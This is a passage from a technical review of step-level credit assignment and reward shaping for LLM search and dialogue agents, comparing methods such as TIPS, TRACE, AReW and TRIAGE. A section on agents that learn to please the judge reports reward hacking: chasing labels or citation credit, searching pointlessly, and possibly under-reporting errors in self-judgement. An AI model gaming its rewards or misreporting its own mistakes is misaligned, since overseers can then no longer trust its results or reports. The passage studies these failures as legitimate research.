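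*TIPS* (Xie, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) uses a "teacher" to score each search by how much it raises the likelihood of a correct answer. The teacher is a frozen copy of the agent, not a stronger model, which the method replaces from time to time with a newer copy. Freezing the teacher keeps the measure steady between replacements, but because it is a copy, it has much the same blind spots as the agent.

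TIPS uses potential-based shaping, including the final potential of 0, and Xie and colleagues combine it with PPO. With their settings and a perfect value function, the advantages would be the same with or without shaping. The benefit must therefore come from making learning easier for an imperfect value function.

On seven sets of factual questions, Qwen2.5-7B answered 41.7% correctly on average after training with TIPS, compared with 37.3% after training with plain PPO. Simple rules for scoring each step did much worse. The same model averaged 29.5% when trained with a bonus for correct tool calls, so adding step rewards can make an agent perform worse than using the final reward alone.

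Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, keep the scoring model frozen throughout training, as a copy of the agent before reinforcement learning. They also change the scale. A rise in log-likelihood from −5.1 to −5.0 barely affects whether the model can produce the answer, while a rise from −0.2 to −0.1 halves the remaining gap. Writing $\bar\ell_k$ for the average log-probability of each token of the answer after $k$ tool calls, they define the value of a state as

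$$V_k=\log\frac{-\bar\ell_0+\epsilon}{-\bar\ell_k+\epsilon}$$

and reward each call with the change in $V$. With their setting of $\epsilon=0.1$, the first of those rises earns about 0.02 and the second about 0.41. The changes cancel in the same way as potentials, so an agent can't build up credit by adding useless searches. If $\bar\ell$ followed the earlier path of −6, −4, −5 and −3, the credits would be 0.40, −0.22 and 0.50. Their sum is 0.68, exactly what a direct move from −6 to −3 would earn.

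The full method gives up some of this protection. A search often returns only a list of links, and the evidence appears when the agent opens one. TRACE therefore also gives each call a share of the progress made by the next two calls. In tests with Qwen3-4B on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard search questions, moderate sharing raised accuracy from 30.0% to 35.6%, but the longest look-ahead lowered it to 28.9%. Accuracy also fell, to 31.1%, when the step rewards were given the highest weight. Each figure comes from a single training run.

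One of Tao and colleagues' examples shows how a misleading belief can distort the credit. The question was how many of three women shared a certain surname, and the right answer was two. The agent had already found enough for the frozen model to favour that answer. It then searched an incomplete page for the surname and got "No matches". The frozen model's belief in the right answer dropped, and the search received a credit of −4.05. The search was penalised even though the mistake was treating a missing name as evidence that none of the women had it.

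### Scoring the evidence without the agent's words

A model's probability for the right answer can also rise because of something the agent wrote. If an agent mentions several possible answers in its reasoning, the model may give one of them a higher probability even though no search found anything. Wang and colleagues, whose search agents learned to repeat queries under a final reward, avoid this by giving the scoring model only the question and the documents retrieved so far. Rewording a thought or a query then can't change the score unless it leads to different documents.

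They also tested two ways to add up the changes. Suppose three searches change the log-likelihood by +4, −3 and 0, for a net gain of 1. One version limits each change to between −2 and +2 before adding them. The changes become +2, −2 and 0, which sum to zero, so the first search gets no credit. Clipping both sides here removes credit the agent has earned, whereas ΔBelief-RL clips only the negative changes and so gives the agent unearned credit. Accuracy was slightly higher without the limit, by 0.2 points with Qwen2.5-3B and 1.0 points with the 7B model.

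A search that finds a necessary fact may not immediately make the correct answer more likely. For example, if the question asks for the nationality of a film's director, finding the director's name may not make "French" more likely. Wang and colleagues partly address this by including the gains from later searches in the credit for earlier ones. To keep useless searches from getting credit for those gains, they remove any positive credit from a search that returns no new documents. An unhelpful search that returns a new document can still get credit for later gains.

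Pang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *ICA*, don't use answer likelihoods at all. They compare the success rates of rollouts that found a given page and rollouts that didn't:

$$\Delta_e=\Pr(\text{success}\mid \text{found }e)-\Pr(\text{success}\mid \text{did not find }e)$$

They rank the pages by this difference and reward a search or page visit if it brings in at least one of the top pages. The training code still has to check whether the final answer is correct, but it doesn't need a model that assigns a sensible probability to the exact wording of that answer.

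With small groups, this ranking is very noisy. Suppose two of eight rollouts succeed. A useful page opened by both successful rollouts and one failed one scores 2/3 − 0/5 = 0.67. An irrelevant page that only one successful rollout happened to open scores 1/1 − 1/7 = 0.86, so it ranks higher. The method also gives searches no credit when every rollout in a group has the same result.

Pang and colleagues checked the ranking by having a model answer questions using only part of the evidence. The model was right 71.0% of the time with the highest-ranked pages, 58.2% with random ones and 50.2% with the lowest-ranked ones. So the scores, though noisy, do help identify useful pages.

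ICA is also designed to encourage long searches. A wrong answer after very little searching receives a reward close to −1, but the penalty shrinks as the agent uses more of its context, falling to −0.5 at a quarter of the available context and to zero at the limit. This protects an agent that searched thoroughly and failed, but it also lets an agent that is likely to fail anyway reduce its penalty by searching pointlessly.

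### Rewarding a clarifying question

An agent working for a human user often lacks information about what the user wants. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B to ask clarifying questions on behalf of another agent. The tasks come from τ-Bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. The reward is how much the question and its answer raise the average log-likelihood of the user's true goal. Asking nothing gets a reward of 0, so a question that only adds confusion gets a negative reward.

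Subtracting the likelihood of the goal before the exchange from its likelihood afterward was important. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, success averaged 15.4% without clarification and 17.8% with the trained clarifier. When Deng and colleagues rewarded only the likelihood afterward, success fell to 12.8%. The untrained clarifier asked 4.2 questions per task and didn't help, while the trained one asked 1.3.

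The gain of 2.4 points is only about two extra tasks out of 115 for the shop and one or two out of 50 for the airline. But better questions could hardly have helped this agent more, because it succeeded only 18% of the time even when it received the user's full intentions at the start. Across five agents, the trained clarifier raised average success from 23.6% to 27.3%.

In a separate test that varied how many clarifying questions the agent could ask, average success rose from about 15% to over 21% at intermediate limits, then levelled off or fell at higher ones. Deng and colleagues suggest that too many questions clutter the conversation and distract the agent.

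If the simulated user reveals its whole goal when asked any vague question, the clarifier can earn a high reward without learning to ask anything specific. Deng and colleagues therefore trained with a strict user that gives information only when asked specific, relevant questions. Real users may be vague, change their minds or reveal more than they were asked for, so a clarifier trained on one simulated style may need retraining for another.

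All these methods require a way to identify success during training, and most require the exact answer. This works for a secret word or a short factual answer. But a good travel plan or a repaired program can take many forms, and a method that rewards the likelihood of one reference version may penalise information that leads to an equally good alternative. Tao and colleagues suggest that coding agents may need a different measure of progress, such as the results of running the program.

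### Comparing the gains

The table compares five methods with outcome-only training on their own tasks.

| Method | Source of the step signal | Model and task | Outcome reward only | With step signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ΔBelief-RL | The agent's own belief | Qwen3-4B, Twenty Questions | 24.4% | 33.7% |
| TIPS | A periodically refreshed copy of the agent | Qwen2.5-7B, factual questions | 37.3% | 41.7% |
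| TRACE | A frozen copy of the starting model | Qwen3-4B, BrowseComp-Plus | 30.0% | 35.6% |
| Evidence-based credit | A copy of the agent that sees only the question and documents | Qwen2.5-7B, factual questions | 37.8% | 42.6% |
| ICA | Success rates of rollouts that found a page | Qwen3-VL-8B, GAIA | 60.2% | 69.9% |

Every method improved on its baseline, but the gains aren't comparable across rows. GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants. The ICA result covers only 103 of them, so its lead of nearly ten points amounts to ten questions. ICA also changes the penalty for wrong answers, which may account for part of the gain.

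Baselines differ a lot even on similar tasks. The experiments on TIPS and evidence-based credit both used Qwen2.5-7B, the same seven test sets, and training questions from the same two sources. Yet plain GRPO averaged 28.5% in Xie and colleagues' experiments and 37.8% in Wang and colleagues'. That gap is about twice the gain from either method, so the 0.9-point difference between TIPS and evidence-based credit is weak evidence of which is better.

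### Separating the reward from its placement

Most of these comparisons change both the information reward and the part of the rollout that receives credit. Huang, Hou and colleagues separate the two in a controlled study, *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (October 2026). They trained Qwen3-4B on 14,000 synthetic questions with known intermediate steps and supporting passages.

One question asks which dynasty the father of Burma's king from 1171 to 1174 belonged to. The agent needs to identify the king, then his father and then the father's dynasty. The researchers compared three ways to reward retrieved passages:

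- *Coverage* is the share of the steps for which the agent has found the supporting passages.
- *Coverage with dependencies* counts a step only once the agent has also found the evidence for the steps before it.
- *Answer match* checks whether the final answer appears anywhere in the retrieved text.

If the agent has found passages about the king and the dynasty but nothing that links the king to his father, coverage is 2/3, while coverage with dependencies is 1/3.

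They then used each signal as a bonus in two ways. The first adds the bonus to the rollout's final reward, so GRPO spreads it evenly over everything the agent wrote. The second compares searches at the same position in different rollouts and gives the extra credit only to the words of the query that found the evidence.

All three signals worked better when they credited the search itself rather than the whole rollout. Outcome-only training reached an average score of 51.3 on seven question sets, where the score measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the reference answer. Coverage raised this to 52.6 when Huang and colleagues added it to the whole rollout and to 54.3 when they attached it to the search. With dependencies, a stricter definition of progress, the scores were 52.8 and 53.0, almost the same as coverage for the whole rollout but lower for the search.

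A shuffling test gives stronger evidence that the placement of credit matters. The researchers kept the same amounts of credit but swapped them between searches at the same position in different rollouts. The score fell from 54.3 to 52.2 for coverage and from 53.5 to 50.4 for answer match, and the 50.4 is lower than the score from outcome-only training. The benefit of the step signal therefore depends largely on giving credit to the search that earned it.

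They also tested whether the signal helps mainly by supplying feedback when every rollout in a group has the same score. Restricting coverage credit to those groups lowered the average by 2.3 points, while restricting it to the other groups lowered the average by only 0.3. Most of the benefit therefore came from groups where the final reward already provided a signal but couldn't show which searches deserved the credit. Both restrictions also reduced the total credit, which makes the comparison less exact.

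It is still unclear which words should receive the credit. Huang and colleagues got their best results when they gave it only to the query. When Wang and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 37.2% from outcome-only training. Also crediting the reasoning before the query raised accuracy to 38.1%. Wang and colleagues argue that the agent decides what to search for while reasoning, so the reasoning should share the credit. The two studies differ in their models, signals and scaling, and neither result settles the question for other agents.

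Huang and colleagues also measured how much evidence the agent found. On 1,200 separate questions, average coverage rose from 27.5% with outcome-only training to 32.0% with coverage credit. The number of searches per question barely changed, from 2.45 to 2.55, so the agent trained with coverage credit found more per search. This is direct evidence that a step reward can improve information seeking beyond what a final reward achieves.

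There was less sign that the agent used the evidence better. When the two agents had found the same share of the evidence, the one with coverage credit did not consistently give better answers. This comparison is imperfect because the two agents reached a given level of coverage on different sets of questions. But the pattern makes sense, because the agent earns a coverage reward for finding a passage whether or not it uses the passage. Zhai and colleagues found nearly the reverse with outcome rewards, which improved the use of retrieved pages more than the searches.

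## Redistributing the final reward and judging individual steps

Information-gain rewards require calculating how much more probable each reply made the right answer. A rougher signal is often easier to get. For example, if a patient replies "I cannot answer this question", the agent has plainly learned nothing. Several methods use such rough labels to move credit between the steps of a rollout.

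### Moving credit within a rollout

Zou and colleagues propose AReW (advantage reweighting) as a remedy for self-locking. The method starts by labelling steps. A question gets +1 if the reply reveals something useful and −1 if it doesn't. A belief update gets +1 if the agent's stated confidence in the right answer rises and −1 if it falls. Steps the rules can't classify get 0.

The training code then turns the labels into weights. In a rollout with $P$ positive and $N$ negative labels, a step with label $z_t$ gets the weight

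$$u_t=\begin{cases}\;\;\,1/P & \text{if } z_t=+1\\ -1/N & \text{if } z_t=-1\\ \;\;\,0 & \text{if } z_t=0\end{cases}$$

so the weights in each rollout add up to zero. Training adds them to the usual advantages, $\hat A_t=A_t+\lambda u_t$, where $\lambda$ sets their strength. The final reward stays as it was, and so does the target of PPO's value function.

Suppose the medical agent asks eight questions, two of which bring out new facts, and then gives the wrong diagnosis. The two useful questions get +1/2 each and the other six get −1/6 each. If the rollout's advantage is −0.58 and $\lambda$ is 1, the useful questions end up at −0.08 and the others at −0.75, so most of the penalty on the useful questions is removed. If every rollout in a GRPO group fails, the ordinary advantages are all zero, but the labels still give the two useful questions a higher advantage than the other six.

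Labels on questions can't help when every question in a rollout is useless, because there is no positively labelled question to move credit to. Unlike potential-based shaping, AReW also doesn't guarantee that the policy that earns the most reward stays the same. Its weights always favour steps with positive labels, so misleading labels can lead the agent to a worse policy. In the medical task, for example, a question can earn a positive label by revealing a new fact that is irrelevant to the diagnosis.

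Zou and colleagues compared AReW with plain PPO on seven tasks, using two models and two versions of the method (labels on questions only, or on belief updates as well). They report notable gains in 27 of the 28 comparisons and a gain of 0.4 points in the other. Qwen2.5-7B's success on MediQ rose from 50.50% to 61.25%. Plain PPO had failed to improve Llama-3.1-8B on preference estimation with three attributes, but with AReW its score rose from 11.0% to 77.7%. GPT-5 also graded the Qwen agents' questions. With AReW, the grades were only slightly higher on MediQ, but they rose from 0.177 to 0.669 on the same preference task.

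In the telecom task, where plain PPO had learned to leave repairs to the customer, AReW raised the average reward from 0.20 to 0.50, and the agent used its own tools more. In a version without a customer, Zou and colleagues gave negative labels for failed or repeated tool calls and positive labels for progress, such as completing an action on the benchmark's list of expected actions. Reward rose and tool errors fell sharply. But a label that confirms an expected action reveals part of the solution, so this result reflects extra supervision as well as better use of the final reward.

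### How accurate the labels need to be

In theory, the labels only have to be right more often than wrong. Zou and colleagues derive the extra improvement in action selection from one small update as

$$\eta\,W\,(2\,\mathrm{Acc}-1)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $W$ is a positive scale and Acc is the share of labels that match the true sign of a step's value. Steps with more influence on the update count for more in this share, so labels that are right about trivial questions and wrong about decisive ones can still do harm. At an accuracy of one half, the expected improvement is zero.

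To test this, they flipped each label at random with a fixed probability and trained Qwen2.5-7B again.

| Labels flipped | Preference estimation, three attributes | FloDial, hard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO, no labels | 18.3% | 21.3% |
| 0% | 80.3% | 36.0% |
| 10% | 40.0% | 30.3% |
| 20% | 65.0% | 29.0% |
| 30% | 31.3% | 27.6% |
| 40% | 22.3% | 30.6% |
| 50% | 30.3% | 23.3% |

The preference scores don't fall steadily as noise increases. Flipping 10% of the labels halved success, but flipping 20% did much less damage. The scores look like fractions of 300 test cases, which would make each score's sampling error about three points at most. A swing of 25 points must therefore come mostly from differences between training runs, and the table has only one score for each noise level.

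At 50%, the labels contain no information, so the theory predicts no benefit. The agent still reached 30.3% success, compared with 18.3% for plain PPO. This may have been a lucky run. The random weights might also have changed the agent's behaviour enough for it to try questions it would otherwise never have sampled, but Zou and colleagues did not test this explanation. When they used equally random labels as ordinary step rewards, success was 18.3%, the same as with plain PPO. On FloDial, random labels added only two points, which is within the sampling error.

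On both tasks, replacing accurate labels with random ones removed more than four-fifths of AReW's gain over plain PPO, so most of the gain depends on labeling individual steps accurately.

In another test, the researchers kept the labels for only the last 40% of turns and set the rest to a constant. Setting them to +1 hurt more than setting them to −1, which suggests that crediting useless questions does more damage than overlooking good ones.

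### Lookups that leave no trace

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Coverage, Not Targeting* that picking out steps to credit is the wrong aim for many agents. Their main experiments use the retail tasks of τ²-bench, in which an agent helps a customer with requests such as exchanging an item. The agent must look up the customer, retrieve the order and find the replacement before entering the exchange in the shop's database. A program then compares the database's final state with the correct one.

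This checker can't detect a lookup, because reading from a database doesn't change it. When the researchers measured progress turn by turn from changes in the database, 98% of rollouts made all their progress in a single turn. Yet successful rollouts took five to eight tool calls, and the final entries relied on order and item numbers that earlier lookups returned. A step reward based on this checker would therefore give no credit for the steps that gather information.

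Zhou and colleagues summarise the problem as *verifier information density*,

$$V_d=\frac{k}{C}$$

where $C$ is the number of steps that success requires and $k$ is the number whose correctness the checker reveals separately. For the retail tasks, $k=1$ and $C$ is between 5 and 8, so the density is between 0.12 and 0.20. Checking more often helps only partly. BFCL V3, a benchmark for tool use, runs its checker after every turn, but the checker still registers only about two of every five or six steps, a density of about 0.4. Without labels for the lookups, the density can't exceed the share of necessary steps that change something.

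To compare ways of assigning credit, the researchers collected one batch of rollouts from Qwen3-14B and trained several copies of the model on that same batch. They repeated this with five random seeds. The score is the average share of the necessary database changes that the agent gets right.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.522 |
| Reward for complete success only | 0.484 |
| Graded reward, spread evenly over all turns | 0.563 |
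| Graded reward, concentrated on turns with measured progress | 0.510 |
| Graded reward, concentrated on random turns (four seeds) | 0.513 |

The last row is a *shuffled control*, which keeps the sizes of the credits but assigns them to random turns. If crediting the progress turns helped because of what happened in those turns, shuffling should have made the result worse. Instead, the result was 0.014 better with shuffling on the four seeds that had both versions. Zhou and colleagues conclude that leaving most turns without credit causes the harm, and that it hardly matters which turns those are.

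The 95% interval for that difference runs from −0.07 to +0.10, so the retail experiment doesn't rule out a fairly large benefit from choosing the right turns. In a more precise repeat on BFCL with Qwen3-8B and eight seeds, concentrating credit on the steps that the checker registers lowered success by 3.6 points, and concentrating it on random steps lowered success by 3.4 points.

The evidence that the success-only reward does harm is weaker. The score fell on four of the five seeds, and a paired t-test on the differences gives a p-value of about 0.09. About 35% of the groups had no difference in reward under the success-only version, compared with 10% under the graded one, so the model had less to learn from. Training with only three reward levels gave a score of 0.560, almost as high as with the finely graded reward.

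All of these comparisons cover a single policy update, on 48 rollouts per seed in the retail tasks. Zhou and colleagues stopped there because after one update each copy would start collecting different rollouts, which would mix the effects of credit with the effects of new data. The comparisons therefore don't show what the agents would learn over hundreds of updates. In the travel-planning experiments of Wu and colleagues, full training runs with a success-only reward raised success severalfold, so an agent may still end up performing well after a poor first update.

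The amount of credit differs between the versions too. An even spread gives every turn the full advantage, while the concentrated versions divide one advantage among a few turns. Zhou and colleagues limited the size of the updates, and they also ran a test with equal totals, using BFCL and ToolACE-2-8B, a model built for tool use. Over 20 seeds, these were the differences from dividing one advantage equally among all turns:

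| Where the credit went | Difference in success |
|---|---|
| One turn | −4.8 points |
| The roughly three steps that the checker registers | −1.7 points |
| All tool calls | +1.0 points |
| Every turn, with the full advantage each | +3.3 points |

Crediting only the steps that the checker registers was thus 5.0 points worse than spreading credit evenly, as is usual. Of those points, 3.3 came from the smaller total credit and 1.7 from leaving turns out, but the 1.7-point difference isn't statistically significant. The evidence against concentrating credit on a single turn is much stronger than the evidence against concentrating it on three.

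Zhou and colleagues also propose a density threshold for when targeted credit helps. In a simulation with a tiny network and a known chain of necessary steps, targeted credit beat evenly spread credit only when the density exceeded about 0.8. The threshold did not appear in the language model Qwen3-8B. When they raised its density by supplying correct information about the lookups, targeted credit still did no better than evenly spread credit. Density may explain why a database checker is a poor guide to lookups, but it doesn't yet predict when targeted credit will help.

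*Reward-to-go* restores credit to the lookups by crediting each turn with all the progress the agent makes from that turn onward. A lookup therefore shares in the credit for the database entry that follows it. On BFCL with Qwen3-8B, reward-to-go scored highest of eight versions, 4.5 points above the version that credits the steps the checker registers, although the test had only five seeds.

No method of redistributing credit could help the weakest models. Llama-3.1-8B made the required lookups in the retail tasks, but only half of the details in its final entries came from those lookups, compared with all of them for the Qwen model. Llama solved about 2% of the tasks. In Zou and colleagues' terms, its weakness was belief tracking more than action selection.

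### Whether the two studies conflict

AReW picks out individual steps and improves results, while the coverage experiments showed no benefit from choosing which steps to credit. An important difference is that AReW adds its weights to the ordinary advantages, so a step without a label keeps its existing credit, whereas the concentrated versions in the coverage study take credit away from most of the rollout.

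AReW's labels depend on the reply, so they apply directly to questions and other information-seeking steps, whereas labels based on database progress omit those steps. Zou and colleagues also trained over many updates, so small differences in credit could accumulate.

The results would conflict more directly if AReW worked just as well with its labels shuffled between steps. In the closest test to this, flipping half of the labels removed most of the gain. Huang and colleagues similarly found that swapping credit between searches lowered search agents' scores. Adding AReW's labels to the retail tasks, with and without shuffling, would give a clearer answer.

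The method in *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) also supports this reading. A search agent summarises its progress and cites the earlier turns that contained important evidence. In successful rollouts, training multiplies the advantage of the cited turns, with an extra boost for turns cited in several successful rollouts but no failed ones. Turns cited in both successful and failed rollouts lose the boost. In failed rollouts, turns can get more blame if they are cited repeatedly and only in failures. Turns that the agent doesn't cite keep their ordinary credit.

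| Accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, equal credit for every turn | 32.1% | 36.9% |
| Self-Credit with random citations | 32.5% | 38.6% |
| Self-Credit with the agent's own citations | 40.6% | 47.0% |

Using random citations barely improved on equal credit, while using the agent's own citations improved on it by eight to ten points. The test set has only 83 questions, so the lead over random citations is about seven questions. The agents trained with their own citations also found the needed evidence more often. The 32B agent opened a page containing it for 49.4% of the questions, compared with 25.3% for the agent with summaries and equal credit. Choosing the right turns to credit can therefore help when a method preserves the credit of the other turns.

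A more cautious design changes the size of each turn's credit but never its sign. *AgentOPSD* (Li, 2026) multiplies each turn's advantage by a positive factor within fixed limits. The factor depends on how much more likely the agent's action becomes when a copy of the model gets written advice about the task. With this method, Qwen2.5-7B reached 89.1% on ALFWorld's household tasks, compared with 81.2% with GRPO. Because the factor is always positive, a bad score can't turn credit into blame, but a useless step in a successful rollout still gets some credit.

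### Using a model to label steps

Simple rules can tell whether a patient revealed a new fact, but they are less useful for judging whether it was sensible to open a particular cupboard. *TRIAGE* (2026) uses a language model to sort each action into one of four roles, with a fixed amount of credit for each:

- *Decisive progress* (+1) completes part of the task, such as picking up the right object.
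- *Useful exploration* (+0.5) reveals something relevant, such as the contents of an unopened cupboard.
- *No progress* (−0.1) changes nothing but does no harm.
- *Regression* (−0.5) damages progress or repeats an earlier action without learning anything.

The separate role for exploration matters because a judge that scores only task progress may treat opening a cupboard as wasted effort. The same action can also change from exploration to regression, as when the agent opens the cupboard again with nothing new to learn.

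Training multiplies the credit by a small factor (0.2 in ALFWorld) and adds it to the GRPO advantage. In a group with two successes out of eight, the advantage of a regression in a successful rollout falls from +1.73 to +1.63, and that of useful exploration in a failed rollout rises from −0.58 to −0.48. If all eight rollouts fail, useful exploration gets +0.10 and a regression gets −0.10, while GRPO alone would give both zero. A final rescaling across the batch changes these numbers but not their order. The labels may therefore have most of their effect in groups where all rollouts succeed or all fail, but *TRIAGE* doesn't report results for those groups separately.

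The table gives success rates for Qwen2.5-7B. The judge is Qwen3-8B.

| | ALFWorld | Search questions | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 79.6% | 43.3% | 70.1% |
| One progress score per action, same judge | 84.8% | 45.9% | 72.1% |
| Four roles | 87.5% | 48.1% | 77.2% |
| Four roles, no credit for exploration | 85.8% | 47.5% | 75.5% |
| Four roles, no penalty for regressions | 81.4% | 46.7% | 73.1% |
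| Four roles, judge answers without reasoning first | 76.8% | 45.0% | 65.4% |

Most of the gain came from penalising regressions. Credit for exploration added 0.6 to 1.7 points, which could be chance on any one task, although all three results were positive. In ALFWorld and WebShop, the agents also finished tasks in 10 to 15% fewer turns than agents trained with GRPO. They probably learned to avoid repeating themselves more than they learned to explore further, but *TRIAGE* doesn't measure how much of the environment they discovered.

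The results depend heavily on the judge. When the same model judged without reasoning first (last row), results were worse than plain GRPO on two of the three benchmarks. It was especially poor at finding regressions in successful rollouts, where its F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) was 29%, compared with 86% when it reasoned first. People had labelled only 135 actions for this check, and 35 of them were regressions in successful rollouts. The training code doesn't give the judge the rollout's outcome, but the judge's input includes up to five turns after the action, so it can sometimes include the ending.

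An agent can also judge its own work. *My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called FAULT, in which the agent reads its finished rollout, lists its errors by type and quotes the step where each occurred. A program checks that each quote appears in the rollout. The training code then estimates from final results which types of error tend to accompany failure and sets the penalties accordingly. It keeps the total penalty small enough that a failed rollout cannot outscore a successful one.

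With Qwen3-4B, FAULT raised success on ALFWorld's household tasks to 91.0%. GiGPO, which compares actions taken from similar situations, reached 80.6% from the same fine-tuned starting point. On search questions, however, FAULT averaged 43.8% and GiGPO 46.5%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that step-level credit helps more in long tasks, since the household tasks allowed 30 steps and the search tasks at most four. The household tasks also offer many chances to revisit a place, which is an easy error to spot, while judging whether a search query was well chosen may be harder.

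### Agents that learn to please the judge

Once a label affects training, an agent can learn to earn good labels without getting better at the task. Zou and colleagues tested for this by randomly changing some negative labels in preference estimation to positive. They compared AReW with a version that treated the same labels as ordinary step rewards.

| Negative labels flipped | Method | Positive labels per negative label | Success |
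|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Step reward | 5.94 | 23.3% |
| 30% | AReW | 1.58 | 30.7% |
| 50% | Step reward | 7.26 | 17.3% |
| 50% | AReW | 4.22 | 26.0% |

The ratios count tokens, so longer steps weigh more. Zou and colleagues interpret the high ratios to mean that the agent was chasing false labels. But because the flips were random, the agent couldn't have learned which of its mistakes would earn a positive label. The 30% figures imply that about 79% of the step-reward agent's output would have had positive labels before any flips, compared with about 45% for AReW. So the step-reward agent had apparently become better at earning real positive labels, yet it succeeded less often. This suggests that even correct labels are an incomplete measure of good questioning.

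AReW limits the incentive to collect labels because the positive weights in a rollout always add up to 1. Ten positive labels get a tenth of the weight each, whereas with step rewards they earn ten times as much as one label. AReW also did better with accurate labels, at 80.3% against 73.7% in preference estimation and 36.0% against 33.0% on FloDial.

A search agent can also learn to search too much. When Yin and colleagues removed the extra blame for turns that only failed rollouts cited, their 8B agent searched excessively and failed to commit to an answer, and its accuracy fell from 40.6% to 26.5%. They think it had learned to pursue the extra credit for cited turns. An agent that chooses its own citations could also cite every turn, which is one reason they check citations against the results of other rollouts.

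An agent that judges its own steps could also avoid penalties by reporting fewer errors. To guard against this, Zhu and colleagues exclude the text of the diagnosis from the policy update, so training never directly rewards a lenient report. But the agent and the judge share weights, so changes to the agent can still affect its reports indirectly. In one training run, the share of reference errors that the agent reported rose from 0.66 to 0.71, whereas growing leniency would have lowered it. The reference came from a stronger model's diagnoses, so this check wouldn't catch errors that both models miss.

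### Checking step scores by replaying the step

To test FAULT, a separate model marked the decisive error in each of 300 failed rollouts. FAULT gave its largest penalty to exactly that step in 82 cases, compared with 21 for GiGPO. This is a clear improvement, but comparing one model's judgement with another's can't show whether a step affected the result.

*Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026) measures the effect of a step by replaying the game from that point. The experiment returns an ALFWorld game to the moment before a chosen action and carries out either the original action or one of four alternatives. Qwen2.5-7B then plays on to the end. The effect of the step is the success rate after the original action minus the average success rate after the alternatives.

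Even this measure is noisy. At each of 172 steps, Zhang ran every option 16 times, then repeated the procedure with new random seeds, for 27,520 continuations in total. The two sets of estimates agreed fairly well in size (Pearson correlation of 0.74), but much less on which steps mattered more than others (rank correlation of 0.33).

This pattern can arise when a few steps have large effects and the order of the remaining steps is mostly noise. With 16 continuations, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 12.5 points. Only 3 of the 172 effects were clearly different from zero. Agreement was better within single rollouts, with a median rank correlation of 0.60, but Zhang could calculate it for only 29 of the 43 because of ties.

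Two kinds of step score were tested on an earlier set of replays, which had only three continuations per option. Within a rollout, scores from a 72-billion-parameter judge had a median rank correlation of 0.11 with the measured effects, which is small but statistically significant. The other score was based on the probability a model assigned to the agent's action when given the rollout's outcome. Its correlation was 0.02, which is consistent with chance. Noise in the replays would weaken both correlations, so the true correlations may be somewhat higher.

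Zhang then asked whether the scores could help rescue failed attempts. For each of 30 failures, Zhang used a score to choose one of four points at which to intervene, then used the first set of replays to choose the best alternative action there and the second set to test it. With the likelihood score, the new action raised success by 8.5 percentage points over repeating the original action at the same point.

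That gain doesn't show that the score had found the right step, because trying several alternatives might help at any step. When the comparison used a randomly chosen step and picked the action the same way, the score's lead was only 3.3 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 13.3. The judge's lead was 3.5 points, with an interval from 0 to 9.0. Like the shuffled control, the comparison with a random choice removes much of the apparent evidence for the score. The scores may well help to locate important steps, but 30 failures are too few to tell.

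A score can rank steps badly and still be useful in training. Adding the same amount to the credit of every possible action at a given point leaves the average update unchanged, but it can change how that step ranks against others. Zhang therefore also ran a small training test, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for six more updates with a likelihood score that either included or left out information about how the rollout ended. The two versions solved 70 and 72 of 128 tasks. In the version with that information, rewards varied within only 7 of the 96 training groups, so the score could make little difference.

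## Training exploration as a goal of its own

Dividing credit more accurately doesn't help if a task gives the agent no reason to explore. Several methods therefore reward the agent for discovering more of its environment, for succeeding on a later attempt at the same task, or for novelty.

### Rewarding coverage

Ye and colleagues, who found that task-only training lowered agents' coverage of their surroundings, also tried rewarding coverage. In their *interleaved* training, five out of every six rollouts are ordinary task attempts with a reward of 1 or 0. In the sixth, the agent has no task, and its reward is the fraction of the environment's checkpoints that it discovers. GRPO compares exploration rollouts only with one another, not with task attempts.

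They also changed how the agent works after training. In *explore-then-act*, the agent first explores for a fixed number of steps without knowing its task. It then summarises what it found, including where things are, what each action requires and what failed. The summary goes into its prompt when it starts the task.

The table shows success rates when the agent starts the task immediately and when it explores first.

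| Success, immediately → after exploring (%) | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, task rewards only | 94.4 → 93.2 | 43.9 → 42.6 | 66.8 → 66.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, coverage rewards only | 60.2 → 65.3 | 10.1 → 14.2 | 46.7 → 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, interleaved | 96.9 → 98.5 | 45.8 → 47.2 | 70.1 → 73.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, task rewards only | 84.6 → 84.3 | 54.9 → 53.1 | 82.2 → 83.1 |
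| Qwen3-4B, coverage rewards only | 49.7 → 54.4 | 26.1 → 28.9 | 70.3 → 73.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, interleaved | 90.5 → 92.7 | 55.2 → 56.9 | 85.9 → 89.0 |

Interleaved training beat task-only training in all six direct comparisons, by 0.3 to 5.9 points. Letting the interleaved agents explore before the task added another 1.4 to 3.6 points. Most of these gains are small, but all are positive. Extra steps alone don't explain the benefit of exploring first, because the task-only agents got the same exploration phase and did slightly worse after it in five of six cases. Ye and colleagues did not test whether the interleaved agents would have gained as much by using those steps for a second attempt at the task.

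Only ALFWorld provides evidence that coverage itself rose, with the interleaved agent discovering more than the task-only agent at every step limit tested. In the bedroom where the task-only agent quit after one look, the interleaved agent reached 87% of the checkpoints in 49 steps. For ScienceWorld and TextCraft, Ye and colleagues report only success rates after interleaved training.

The ratio of exploration rollouts to task attempts affects performance. With Qwen3-4B in ALFWorld, direct success was 84.6% with no exploration rollouts, 90.5% with one for every five task attempts, and 79.5% with five for every task attempt. The main results use the ratio that did best in this test, so the ALFWorld figures for this model are probably slightly too high.

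### What coverage leaves out

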